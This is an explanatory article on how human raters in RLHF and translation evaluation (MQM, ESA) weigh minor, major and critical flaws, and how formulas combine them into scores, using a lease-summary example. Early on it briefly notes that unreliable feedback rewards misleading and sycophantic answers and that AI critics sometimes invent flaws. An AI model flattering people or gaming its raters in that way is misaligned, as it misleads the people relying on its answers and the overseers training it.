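# How raters weigh minor and critical flaws when they judge an AI's answer

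## From a list of flaws to one judgment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. Raters, usually paid contractors, read the model's answers and record which one is better, or how good each one is. Some raters also see a critique, which is a list of an answer's flaws written by a person or another AI. Each flaw may carry a severity label such as minor, major or critical. The rater then has to turn the list into a single score or preference. The model learns from this overall judgment, so if raters let six typos outweigh one false statement, they push the model to favor correct spelling over accuracy.

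*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that outputs a single number for how good a piece of text is. Finally, they generate many answers with the first model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI established this procedure with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

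RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on worked examples and on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. AI systems now make many of the judgments that people once made, and Lambert reports that academic work finds AI and human preference data about equally useful. The leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

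In the basic recipe, the reward model learns from texts and raters' preferences between them. If a rater has a list of flaws, it affects training only through the rater's preference. Two raters who agree on every flaw but weigh the flaws differently can therefore teach the reward model different things.

Critiques were introduced because raters miss flaws. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, call the limits of human evaluation a fundamental limitation of RLHF, and expect that even seasoned experts will at some point be unable to assess a model's output reliably. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that unreliable feedback rewards answers that only look good, including misleading and sycophantic ones. A critique should help because checking a flaw that someone has pointed out takes less effort than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022),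 in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of a bug in a program. OpenAI has trained critic models for this reason, with mixed success. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), these critics help people find flaws but also make some up.

### Finding, labelling and weighing

Judging an answer by its flaws involves three separate steps. The first is to find a flaw, such as a wrong date. The second is to label it, deciding whether a wrong date is minor or major in this answer. The third is to weigh it, deciding how much it and the other flaws should lower the judgment of the whole answer. One person may do all three, but when an AI writes the critique, it may find and label the flaws and leave only the weighing to the rater.

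In the study by Saunders and colleagues, OpenAI's contractors read a passage and several model-written answers about it, mostly summaries of some aspect of the text. For each answer, they wrote critiques, each describing one flaw, starting with the most serious. They labeled each critique minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. They also rated the answer from 1 to 7. One rule linked the rating to the critiques, requiring at least one critique for any answer rated below 7.

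A small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a list of flaws does not settle the verdict on its own. An AI read four reviewers' written critiques from ICLR, a machine learning conference, and inferred the rating that each critique seemed to support. It inferred 6, 8, 6 and 8, while the reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The first reviewer, whose rating was three points below the AI's, may have weighed the stated flaws more harshly than the AI did, or may have left the deciding flaw out of the critique. Four ratings are too few to show which explanation is right, and the AI may simply have been lenient.

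In the other half of the trial, four people worked from one shared critique written by an AI. They gave scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, a much narrower spread than the original reviewers'. So some of the disagreement between reviewers may come from their having different lists of flaws in mind. But the paper notes that the shared critique may also have anchored the four scores. If it did, their agreement is weak evidence of how each person weighs flaws independently.

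A combining rule is a formula or habit for turning a set of labelled flaws into an overall judgment. Raters of AI answers mostly don't write theirs down. To study one, a researcher needs both the labelled flaws and the overall score for many texts, ideally from the same person. Translation research has data of this kind.

### Two methods from translation evaluation

Machine translation systems compete each year at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, where people judge their output. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes two methods, MQM and ESA, as the de facto gold standards there. Annotators mark errors in the translated text under both methods, but the methods differ in who or what produces the final score.

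Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) grew out of two European Union research projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for machine translation at scale. In that study, professional translators read each segment (a sentence or a short paragraph) with the whole document in view and highlighted up to five errors in it. They gave each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and rated it as major (an actual error), minor (a smaller imperfection) or neutral (a matter of taste). A formula, not the translator, then added up the errors, normally counting a major one five times as much as a minor one. The rationale is that anyone who scores a translation already relies on identifying its errors in some way, so it is better to write the errors down and derive the score from them.

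In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators choose the final score themselves instead of having a formula calculate it from the errors they mark. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, dropped the error categories and kept two severities. Annotators first highlight every error as minor (the style, grammar or word choice could be better) or major (the meaning has seriously changed, or the text is hard to read). Then, with their highlights still visible, they move a slider between 0 (no meaning has survived) and 100 (meaning and grammar are perfect). Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues thought that marking the errors first would prime annotators to score more accurately.

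ESA has since moved closer to how raters compare AI answers. For its 2026 campaign, WMT (2026) adopted contrastive ESA, in which the annotator sees several translations of the same text side by side, marks the errors in each and gives each its own score. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the format with professional translators working from English into Japanese. Three translations at a time worked best, with the time per segment falling from 78 to 54 seconds and annotators agreeing more closely. A translation lost about half a point out of 100, on average, when a stronger one appeared beside it.

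### What the translation data can and cannot reveal

MQM data are of little use for learning how people weigh flaws, because the annotators never do the weighing. In ESA, the same person labels the errors and sets the overall score for each segment, so an analyst can infer which rule for combining errors best fits the scores. For example, an analyst can estimate the exchange rate between minor and major flaws, which is the number of minor errors that lower the overall score as much as one major error. Kocmi and colleagues estimated this rate from annotations of English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human translator.

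Such estimates need some care, partly because annotators do not mark everything they react to. As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced a stretch of some translations with random words and had the same annotators score both the damaged and undamaged versions. They scored the undamaged version higher in 86% of cases but marked the planted error in only 56%. So in at least 30% of cases, the damaged version scored lower although the annotator had not marked the damage as an error. An analyst who looks only at the marked errors will attribute some of that drop to them.

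The annotators were also partly taught how to weigh errors. In the tutorial that opened the campaign, they learned to give 80 to a translation with one minor error and 20 to a translation with one badly wrong phrase. Another item had them give about 70 to a translation that sounded unnatural, even though they marked no errors in it. Because the annotators had seen these few examples, their ESA scores can't be treated as untrained instinct.

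Raters differ more than one might expect in how many flaws they find, and this can look like a difference in how they weigh them. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators repeat part of an earlier WMT campaign, the new group marked 0.53 errors per segment, where the old group had marked 3.37. Both groups labeled 67% of their errors minor, and their scores were calculated with the same formula. Their average MQM scores were far apart (−1.2 against −7.1) because they had found different numbers of flaws.

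*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap when it compared WMT's ESA annotations with those of highly skilled professional translators who used a newer method called RATE. The WMT annotations covered only 21% of the errors that the RATE translators marked, while the RATE translators caught 90% of the errors in the WMT annotations. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), separate rounds of human annotation overlapped less on minor errors than on major ones. Two raters who disagree about an answer full of small faults may therefore have noticed different faults.

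An ESA annotator may call an error major because the whole translation already seems poor, so the strong correlation between one person's labels and scores doesn't show that the labels affect the scores. An experiment could settle this by showing raters the same flaw under different labels, but such experiments appear to be scarce. ESA's evidence also comes from translation, where there is a source text to check against. A rater of an AI's advice on a rental dispute often has no such reference. ESA also has no critical label.

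### Three answers

Suppose that a tenant gives an AI the text of a lease and asks for a summary. Three answers come back.

- Answer A has six minor flaws: a typo, a repeated sentence, a clumsy heading, an unnecessary opening remark, one date in a different format from the rest, and a paragraph that runs on too long. Everything it states about the lease is correct.
- Answer B reads well and has one major flaw. It gives the notice period as one month when the lease requires three.
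- Answer C has the wrong notice period from B and all six of the minor flaws from A.

Whether A or B should win, and by how much, depends on how many minor flaws equal one major flaw. If minor flaws simply add up and three count as much as one major flaw, A is the worse answer, but if it takes ten, B is worse. A rater might also reject adding them up and hold that no number of typos can equal a mistake that might cost the tenant two months' rent.

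B and C seem easier to compare, because C has all of B's flaws and more. In C, the wrong notice period is one of seven flaws, and the six trivial ones might make the answer look even worse to a rater or make the serious one less noticeable. The judgment may also depend on whether the rater sees B and C together or scores them separately on different days.

All of these questions concern the answer, but a rater can also judge the critique, and much of the research on AI critics has raters do that. McAleese and colleagues ask which of two critiques of the same faulty program is better: one that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, or one that makes no errors but points out only two minor quibbles. That is a sensible question, but answering it doesn't measure how flawed the program is. Saunders and colleagues separate the two judgments, using "critiqueability" for whether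 an answer has any flaws and "helpfulness" for whether a critique points out a real one.

A nit, or nitpick, is a flaw so small that it should not decide the verdict by itself. A nit in an answer counts slightly against the answer, but pointing one out in a critique counts against the critic. McAleese and colleagues, for example, told their contractors to favour critiques that avoid nitpicks. Confusing ratings of answers with ratings of critiques can therefore reverse the sign of a result. A critic who listed all six of answer A's small flaws could earn a poor rating for the list, and that rating would not show whether A deserves to beat B.

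## What minor, major and critical mean, and how consistently they are assigned

The number of minor flaws that equal one major flaw depends on what counts as major. Evaluation schemes define the severity labels differently, and raters using the same definitions often label the same error differently.

### Four ways to define severity

The MQM standard has four levels (none, minor, major and critical) and recommends weights of 0, 1, 10 and 100. Freitag and colleagues kept only neutral, minor and major when they adapted it. Under their definitions, a major error may confuse or mislead the reader, either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it appears in a visible or important part of the text. Readers would notice a minor error and might find the text less clear or appealing, but it wouldn't mislead them. The same kind of error can be minor or major depending on the sentence.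 A missing comma is usually minor, but it is major in "Let's eat, grandma", because without the comma the sentence suggests eating grandma.

Freitag and colleagues dropped "critical" because schemes that include it tend to reserve it for errors that are disproportionately harmful in a particular application, and they were evaluating translation in general. They also expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective, and thought raters would more easily tell a true error from an imperfection. This was their judgment, not a finding, but it is plausible. In the lease example, a wrong notice period is critical for a tenant who is about to move out but much less serious for one who only wants to know whether pets are allowed, so a rater who doesn't know which tenant is asking has to guess how severe the error is.

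A wrong guess would also change the score a lot. Under the standard's weights, moving an error from major to critical adds 90 points, as much as 90 minor errors. Schemes differ in how much weight they give a critical flaw. On the doubling scale that Saunders and colleagues used, it was worth about eight minor ones.

ESA counts text that is hard to read as a major error, whereas Freitag and colleagues list reduced clarity under minor. Raters could therefore mark a convoluted but accurate paragraph as a minor error in an MQM evaluation and a major error in an ESA one, so an estimate from ESA labels of how many minor errors equal one major error may not apply to MQM.

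Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, defined severity by the effect on the reader. In their scheme, Scarecrow, crowdworkers marked problems in short news passages, most of them written by GPT-2, GPT-3 and a similar model. A level 1 error, such as calling a man named Paul "she", has almost no impact on quality. A level 2 error, such as writing about the positive "emoticons" (for "emotions") in cats, is clearly an issue but leaves the text understandable. A level 3 error, such as a passage about a custom poster that has little to do with the prompt, almost completely ruins the text.

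These levels mostly measure how hard the text is to understand, so they are poorly suited to rating false statements that read clearly. Answer B's wrong notice period is easy to understand. A worker might give it a 2 because something is clearly wrong, but it would hardly qualify for a 3, even though it could harm the tenant more than any garbled sentence. Dou and colleagues collected severity labels for more than 41,000 marked passages but left nearly all analysis of the labels to others.

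Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, graded AI models' answers to factual questions from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. The grade applies to the whole answer, not to each flaw:

- 0: correct
- 0.5: a trivial imprecision that wouldn't mislead a careful reader
- 1: a wrong detail in an essentially correct answer, such as a wrong middle name
- 1.5: a wrong claim that could lead to a modestly wrong conclusion
- 2: a significant wrong claim, such as the wrong year for a major event
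- 2.5: several wrong claims, or one that is central to the question
- 3: an answer built around a wrong central claim
- 3.5: a confident but localized invention
- 4: a largely invented answer, such as one describing a court case that never happened

The 2.5 level already includes a small rule for combining errors, since several wrong claims count as much as one wrong central claim. From 3.5 up, the criterion changes from how misleading the answer is to whether the model made something up. An invented book title that nobody relies on could therefore be graded as more severe than the wrong notice period. Wang concludes that severe errors differ from mild ones in kind, not degree, because fabrications were 39% of the errors graded 2 to 4 and none of those graded 0.5 to 1. This is partly circular, since the scale itself uses fabrication to define the grades from 3.5 up.

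In a pilot with 100 answers, a single human rater reliably distinguished six of the nine levels and used the half-point levels less often. One rater can't show how many levels people in general can tell apart, but nine may be too many. Using fewer would change the results, though. Wang ranked models by how quickly their errors become rarer as severity increases, and merging the nine levels into five produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original. The original ranking seems to depend on finer distinctions than the pilot rater could reliably make.

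### How often raters choose the same label

Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators annotate the same translations twice, two months apart. The same annotator marked an overlapping error with the same severity in only 16.9% of cases. Their annotators and those of the earlier WMT campaign matched in this way in 23.7% of cases.

These percentages understate agreement on severity because they are calculated over all errors, including those marked in only one of the two passes. Only 29.3% of errors overlapped between an annotator's two passes, and 50.2% between the two campaigns. Among overlapping errors, the severity matched about 58% of the time for the same annotator and 47% for different annotators.

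That agreement is still poor, because both campaigns labeled about two-thirds of their errors minor, and two people who assigned labels at random in that proportion would match 56% of the time. The comparison with chance is rough, since the overlapping errors may have had a different mix of severities. Two errors also counted as overlapping if they shared any text, so some pairs may be different errors in the same phrase. This is especially likely between the campaigns, because the WMT annotators marked far more errors. The two campaigns may also have used different definitions, since Kocmi and colleagues gave their MQM annotators ESA's wording for minor and major. The data offer little evidence that people apply severity labels consistently, though they don't prove that the labels are arbitrary.

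Whole groups of raters may also differ in what they count as major. In the data of Freitag and colleagues, translators labeled 12% of errors major when judging English-to-German translations and 47% when judging Chinese-to-English ones. Some of this gap probably reflects translation quality, since Chinese to English is harder for machines. But the translators also labeled only 27% of mistranslations major in the German data, compared with 72% in the English. Either mistranslations from Chinese distort the meaning more, or the two groups of translators had different thresholds for calling an error major.

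Agreement was better in the main human study for *ERRORQUAKE*, where three experts graded 519 answers. Wang reports a reliability of 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of all three, where 1 is perfect. The experts had a detailed rubric and gave each answer one grade, so they didn't need to agree on where each error began and ended. The answers were also spread across five severity bands, which tends to raise reliability because raters can easily tell a correct answer from an invented one.

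Raters may not even agree that a mild flaw exists. Dou and colleagues left level 1 grammar errors out of their analyses because the annotations varied too much. Including them would have lowered Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to 0.56 for which words contained a grammar error. They considered values above 0.6 acceptable.

### Labeling two translations side by side

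Some disagreement may arise because raters judge each text in isolation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark MQM errors in two translations of the same text at once. Agreement on which translation scored better, measured by alpha, rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German. This doesn't show that the translators agreed more on severity.

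Song and colleagues also checked whether an annotator marks an error the same way when it appears in both translations. When annotators saw one translation at a time, they marked the same words with the same severity in 26% of cases for Chinese to English and 43% for English to German. When they saw the two translations side by side, they did so in 67% and 78% of cases.

Almost all of this gain came from annotators marking the error both times. Even when they saw the translations separately, annotators who marked the same words in both gave them the same severity in about 98% of cases for Chinese to English and 95% for English to German. The figure was only 58% in the data of Kocmi and colleagues, but those annotators returned after two months, and their errors only had to overlap. People seem able to repeat their own label on identical words within one campaign, but this doesn't show that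 two people would choose the same label.

Seeing both translations may also make annotators stricter. For Chinese to English, major errors rose from about 21% to 36% of all marked errors, while for English to German the share stayed at about 25%. Song and colleagues took the single-translation annotations from a project a year earlier, so the format wasn't the only difference. They also reviewed 50 Chinese-to-English segments by hand and found that annotators had previously missed many of the accuracy errors they marked side by side. This means at least part of the increase came from newly noticed errors rather than stricter labels on old ones.

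### How models assign severity

In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) asked three models from around 2024 to mark errors in Chinese-to-English translations. Human annotators had marked about one major error for every four minor ones. GPT-4o marked about two major errors for every three minor ones, Llama 3 marked equal numbers of each, and GPT-4 Turbo marked more major errors than minor ones.

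Many of the extra errors were real. GPT-4o, for example, marked "The battery is working" as a major error in translating a Chinese sentence that says the battery is in use. The objection is sound, but the error may not be major.

Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to rate severity from 1 to 5 and converted the ratings themselves, counting 4 and 5 as major and 1 to 3 as minor. Major errors fell from 40% of the total to 15%, compared with about 21% for human raters. The labels also matched human ones better, with the F1 score (a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect) rising from 0.51 to 0.65. The resulting translation scores tracked human scores best when the researchers discarded errors rated 1 or 2 and counted only 3 as minor, but the correlation rose only from 0.49 to 0.50. They had also added examples and fuller explanations to the prompt, so the numerical scale may not account for all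 of these improvements.

Newer models can be too harsh as well. For *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang used a pool of open models as judges, including DeepSeek-V3.2. An expert reviewed 340 answers that these judges had graded 2 and decided that 33.5% deserved a 0 or 0.5. Some were correct answers with many caveats, a rounded number or an unexpected synonym, such as "emperor" for "king". Wang puts the corresponding rate for human raters at 13.7%. In the 100-answer pilot, the judges caught every answer that the human rater graded as seriously flawed (2.5 or worse), but fewer than one in five of the answers they placed in that range belonged there.

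Models can also differ from people about which kinds of error are serious. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 university students and four models to score image descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description had one planted error, in a person's age, gender, or the color or type of their clothing. Because there was only one error, the score is a fairly direct measure of how serious it seemed, even though nobody assigned severity labels.

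The students penalized gender errors most, followed by color errors. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models also penalized gender errors most but were lenient on color. The students scored descriptions with a wrong color about 16 points lower than those with a wrong age, while GPT-4o scored them about 2 points higher, which could be due to chance. A fourth model, ByteDance's Doubao, largely matched the students' order but separated the error types less clearly. The order also differed between groups of people. In an earlier experiment that Sun and colleagues built on, crowdworkers penalized color errors most and age errors least, whereas the students were most lenient on clothing type.

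For the models these studies tested, an AI's severity label can't simply replace a human's. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, whose labels may be closer to those people give.

### The cost of one wrong label

Freitag and colleagues chose weights of 1 for minor errors and 5 for major errors partly because those weights produced stable rankings of translation systems. Suppose a rater scores the lease summaries this way, and answer A has three minor flaws instead of six. A gets 3 penalty points and B gets 5 for its wrong notice period, which the rater labels major, so A wins. If the rater labels the wrong notice period minor instead, B's penalty falls to 1 and B wins, even though the rater found the same flaws in the same answers.

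Four points is a lot for a single text, since the average segment lost only 1.2 points in the MQM campaign that Kocmi and colleagues ran. Over many texts, wrong labels in both directions partly cancel out. The two MQM campaigns whose labels matched so poorly still put 74 of 78 pairs of translation systems in the same order. A rater who compares two answers only once doesn't benefit from this averaging, and averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a model's tendency to label too many errors major.

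## Formulas for turning labelled flaws into a score

In the lease example, answer A has six minor flaws, answer B has one major flaw (the wrong notice period), and answer C has all seven. Six simple rules for combining flaws into a score produce four different rankings of these answers.

### Six combining rules

Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the numbers of minor, major and critical flaws in an answer, and let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the penalty points for one flaw of each kind.

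- Weighted sum: score = −(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃). Enough minor flaws always outweigh a serious one. The exchange rate is w₂/w₁ for a major flaw and w₃/w₁ for a critical one.
- Average severity: (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃), or 0 for a flawless answer. Lower is better. Minor flaws can never outweigh a serious one, because an answer with only minor flaws averages w₁ however many it has.
- Worst flaw only: the largest penalty among the flaws present. Minor flaws can't outweigh a serious one, and they stop mattering altogether once there is one.
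- Lexicographic order: compare n₃ first, then n₂ if the critical counts are equal, then n₁ if the major counts are equal too. No number of minor flaws can outweigh a major one, but they do break ties. The rule ranks answers without giving them a score.
- Veto: the answer fails if n₃ is above 0, and otherwise gets its weighted sum. Minor flaws can never outweigh a critical one, but they can still outweigh a major one.
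- Capped sum: the weighted sum, but never lower than −L, where L is the largest penalty allowed. Minor flaws can outweigh any flaw that costs less than L. They can only tie with a flaw that costs L or more.

| Rule | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, serious flaw = 5 | −6 | −5 | −11 | B, A, C |
| Weighted sum, serious flaw = 25 | −6 | −25 | −31 | A, B, C |
| Average severity, serious flaw = 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.57 | A, C, B |
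| Worst flaw only, serious flaw = 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | A, then B and C tied |
| Lexicographic order (critical, major, minor) | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 6 | A, B, C |
| Veto, if the wrong notice period is critical | −6 | fail | fail | A, then B and C tied |
| Sum capped at −25, serious flaw = 25 | −6 | −25 | −25 | A, then B and C tied |

The two weighted sums differ only in the penalty for the wrong notice period. B beats A by one point if the penalty is 5 points, but A wins if it is above 6. A rater who adds up flaws has to decide how many points to deduct for a serious one, even after finding and labeling every flaw carefully.

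Average severity gives the strangest result, scoring C better than B although C has every flaw that B has and six more. Each further typo would improve C's score. That makes the average hard to defend as a measure of quality, even if people sometimes judge this way without meaning to. Even so, Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, had GPT models score each error in a translation out of 100 and tested both adding and averaging the scores. Averaging with GPT-4o mini matched human scores best on one measure of correlation, while adding with GPT-4o did best on two others.

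A weighted sum can rank answers in the same order as a lexicographic rule. The MQM standard's weights of 1, 10 and 100 always do so if no answer has more than nine minor or nine major flaws, because nine minor flaws add up to less than one major flaw. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the limit is four of each.

Vetoes and caps both discard information about bad answers. Once B has failed or reached the cap, C's six extra flaws make no difference. A veto also depends entirely on the critical label, so if the rater labels the wrong notice period as major instead, the veto doesn't apply and B beats A again.

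### Where MQM's weights come from

Freitag and colleagues fixed the penalty for a minor error at 1 and tried penalties from 1 to 10 for a major one. For each value, they resampled their data to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was. They chose a major-error penalty of 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

Freitag and colleagues made two exceptions. If a segment was too garbled for raters to pick out separate errors, they could label it a "non-translation", which carried a penalty of 25 points, the same as five major errors. A minor punctuation error carried a penalty of only 0.1. They reasoned that such errors don't change the meaning and that a program could easily fix them, so they should matter mainly when systems are otherwise equal. This is close to a lexicographic rule that uses punctuation to break ties.

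The penalty for punctuation matters more than its size suggests, because punctuation made up a fifth of all the errors marked in the English-to-German data. The best machine system there, Tohoku-AIP-NTT, had an average penalty of 2.0 per segment, ahead of OPPO's system at 2.2. But Tohoku's system made about five times as many punctuation errors. If each minor one had cost a full point, its penalty would have risen to about 2.6 and OPPO's to only about 2.4, reversing their order. (This assumes that nearly all of both systems' punctuation errors were minor, as they were in the data as a whole.)

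The limit of five errors per segment also changes the combining rule. A segment with only minor errors can lose at most 5 points, the same as a segment with one major error, so minor errors within a segment can tie with a major one but never outweigh it. If each lease summary counted as one segment, A and B would tie at −5, and C would get −9 for the wrong notice period and four of its minor flaws. In a longer text, minor errors can still outweigh a major one because they can be spread over several segments.

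A penalty that ranks systems well may still be wrong for a single text. In the Chinese-to-English data of Freitag and colleagues, the penalty for minor errors was about the same for every system and human translator, between 0.74 and 0.82 points per segment. The penalty for major errors ranged from 2.71 to 5.08 points. Almost all the differences came from major errors, so a wide range of major penalties would have ranked the systems in much the same order. Someone choosing between two texts needs to know far more precisely how many minor errors equal one major error.

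Kocmi and colleagues also note that the formula was meant to preserve the ranking of systems, not to match an annotator's score for a segment. The ratio they recovered from annotators' own scores was still close to the formula's, at 1 to 4.8. But in Kim's data on a set of human translations from WMT, the scores that the formula produced from human error labels had a correlation of only 0.16 with the scores that people gave directly. Different people supplied the labels and the scores, and good translations vary little in quality, so the formula isn't the only reason for the low correlation.

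Developers have applied the same weights to errors found by AI. In *The Devil is in the Errors*, Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM-2 models list the errors in a translation, then deducted roughly 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. At the segment level, this matched human evaluations better than asking the models for a score. But the human evaluations were MQM scores, which favoured a method that used the same formula. When Kim tested a similar method with GPT-4o against scores that people had assigned directly, the correlation was about 0.10. Having the model score each error out of 100 raised the correlation to as much as 0.35.

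An organization can also fit its weights to judgments about whole texts. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) quotes one that did. Its evaluators had been marking errors but accepting or rejecting translations on overall impression. They had rejected some with two or three errors and accepted some with twenty. The organization worked out the average number of errors at the boundary between accepted and rejected translations, then tried several sets of weights to see which came closest to it. It tested the chosen set on new translations and asked evaluators whether the results matched their impressions. This method is better than the ranking test for scoring individual texts, though the weights also reflect any habits the evaluators had.

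### Other weights in use

Lommel and colleagues give MQM's current default weights as 0 for a neutral error, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) also attributes its weights to MQM but uses 10 for a critical error. The study compared three sets of weights on random samples of its data and used 1, 5 and 10 because they gave the most stable scores, so this choice too was based on consistency rather than fit to readers' judgments.

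The European Parliament multiplies minor errors by 50, major ones by 150 and critical ones by 1,500. Only the ratios between these weights affect how texts rank, so three minor errors count as much as one major error, and thirty as much as one critical error. If the wrong notice period were a major error, B would beat A with 150 penalty points to 300, but if it were critical, A would win by 1,200 points.

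MQM users can also give each type of error its own weight. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), part of an MQM tutorial, gives the full formula, which multiplies the number of errors by their severity penalty and type weight, then adds up the results. Two major errors of a type with a weight of 2 therefore deduct 20 points instead of 10. Lommel and colleagues suggest a higher weight for accuracy than for style in legal texts, and the reverse for marketing. With the same severity labels, doubling the weight for accuracy would lower B's score from −5 to −10 and make A the higher-scoring lease summary.

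### Long texts and repeated errors

A weighted sum grows with the length of the text. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of a translation with two major errors, which scores −10. Repeating both the source text and its translation lowers the score to −20, although the quality hasn't changed. The score also has no lower limit unless someone adds a cap. Freitag and colleagues introduced the five-error limit partly to soften this effect, but under that limit a segment with nine major errors scores the same as one with five.

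One mistake can also count twice. In another example from Kocmi and colleagues, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. Correcting it means changing both the main verb and the auxiliary verb elsewhere in the sentence, so the annotator marked two errors. The same can easily happen with AI answers, which often state a key fact in the text and repeat it in a closing list. If B gave the wrong notice period in both places, a rater might deduct 10 points and prefer A, although the AI misread the lease only once.

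No formula can correct for counting the same mistake twice, because the marks don't show whether two errors have the same cause. Raters therefore need instructions on when to group errors. Freitag and colleagues told their raters to mark two mistranslated words in a sentence separately, but to mark only the most severe error where several affected the same stretch of text. Such instructions make the counts more consistent, but they don't establish whether a repeated mistake is twice as bad.

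The usual remedy for length is to divide by it. If P is the total penalty and W the number of words, the penalty rate is 1,000 × P/W points per thousand words. MQM's "raw" score is 100 × (1 − P/W), so a 1,000-word translation with 10 penalty points scores 99. Since most acceptable translations end up very close to 100, Lommel and colleagues also describe a calibrated version that spreads them out:

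calibrated score = 100 − (100 − T) × R/R*

Here R is the text's penalty rate, R* is the highest rate the client will accept, and T is the pass mark. In the paper's example, the client accepts up to 20 penalty points per thousand words and sets the pass mark at 85. A translation with a rate of 15.6 scores 88.3, compared with 98.44 without calibration. Calibration makes scores easier to read but doesn't change how translations rank or how much each error counts relative to the others.

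Dividing by length works better for translations than for AI answers. Lommel and colleagues note that the word count usually comes from the source text, and Transius' *quality metrics*, a framework for legal translation, also uses penalty points per thousand source words. A translator therefore can't improve the score by using more words. An AI answer often has no source text, and dividing by the answer's own length would reward padding. Suppose B has 200 words and A has 300, partly because of its repeated sentence and overlong paragraph. B's rate is 25 points per thousand words and A's is 20, so A now wins because it is wordy. In this case, raters could instead divide all three penalties by the length of the lease, but that wouldn't change the order.

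Length-normalized error counts may also fit people's judgments worse than raw counts do. Kocmi and colleagues compared error counts with the scores that the same annotators gave. Dividing the counts by segment length weakened the correlation from −0.52 to −0.37 for major errors and from −0.20 to −0.13 for minor errors. The segments were a paragraph or shorter, so this doesn't rule out normalization for longer documents.

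### Allowing fewer errors per page in longer texts

Dividing by length assumes that readers will accept twice as many errors in a text that is twice as long. *Preliminary Stage*, another part of the MQM tutorial, gives an example in which 5 minor errors in 500 words get the same penalty as 100 minor errors in 10,000 words. Many people would find the longer text worse. One large buyer of translations, quoted by Lommel and colleagues, would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but would rather fail a seven-page sample at three or four than at seven.

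Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, asked quality managers at three large companies that buy translations how many minor errors would be acceptable in texts from 1 to 20 pages long. They put the questions in random order and told the managers to rely on professional judgment instead of calculating. At all three companies, the acceptable number of errors rose more slowly than the length of the text. At one, the limit was 5 errors in 5 pages, 7 in 10 and 8 in 20.

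To capture this, Gladkoff and colleagues propose a limit that grows with the logarithm of the length:

E(W) = a ln(1 + bW)

E(W) is the highest acceptable penalty for a text of W words, and a and b are positive numbers chosen to fit the curve to what the client will accept. If a client accepts 2 penalty points in 250 words and 5 in 1,000 words, a is 3.688 and b is 0.00288. The limit for 3,000 words is then about 8.4 points, whereas scaling the 1,000-word limit in proportion to length would allow 15. A translation with P penalty points and a pass mark of T scores T + (100 − T) × (1 − P/E(W)). With a pass mark of 80, a 3,000-word translation with 7 penalty points scores about 83 and passes, while one with 9 points fails.

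In one case, a 5,000-word marketing translation with 23 minor errors passed under the linear rule, but human reviewers rejected it. The logarithmic rule set the limit at 16 errors, so the translation failed under that rule too.

The evidence for the logarithm itself is weaker. For one company's answers, Gladkoff and colleagues report that their curve explains 94% of the variation and a straight line only 4%. But they had only seven data points and forced the line to start at zero. Without that restriction, a straight line would explain about 78%. The survey also recorded what managers thought they would accept, not what they did with real translations. The results support a limit that rises more slowly as texts get longer, but not necessarily a logarithmic one.

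Gladkoff and colleagues partly explain the curve by the Weber–Fechner law, under which people notice a change less when there is already a lot of something. They suggest that the first mistranslation in a short paragraph is more jarring than the fifteenth typo in a 20-page document. But if later errors bothered readers less, the managers should have become more tolerant in long texts, and instead they became stricter. This fits better with Lommel and colleagues' explanation that readers who have already met several errors become more alert to new ones. Gladkoff and colleagues also cite the strain of accumulating errors, which would likewise make readers stricter.

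The word "nonlinear" is a little misleading when choosing between A and B, because the curve only changes how the acceptable penalty depends on length. For a text of a given length, every penalty point lowers the score by the same amount, and a major error still counts as much as five minor ones. If A, B and C are equally long, they keep the order they had under the plain weighted sum. Gladkoff and colleagues make a similar distinction, pointing out that even very steep severity weights are simply added up. They also suspect that the curve suits major errors less well, because these are too rare to give a smooth pattern.

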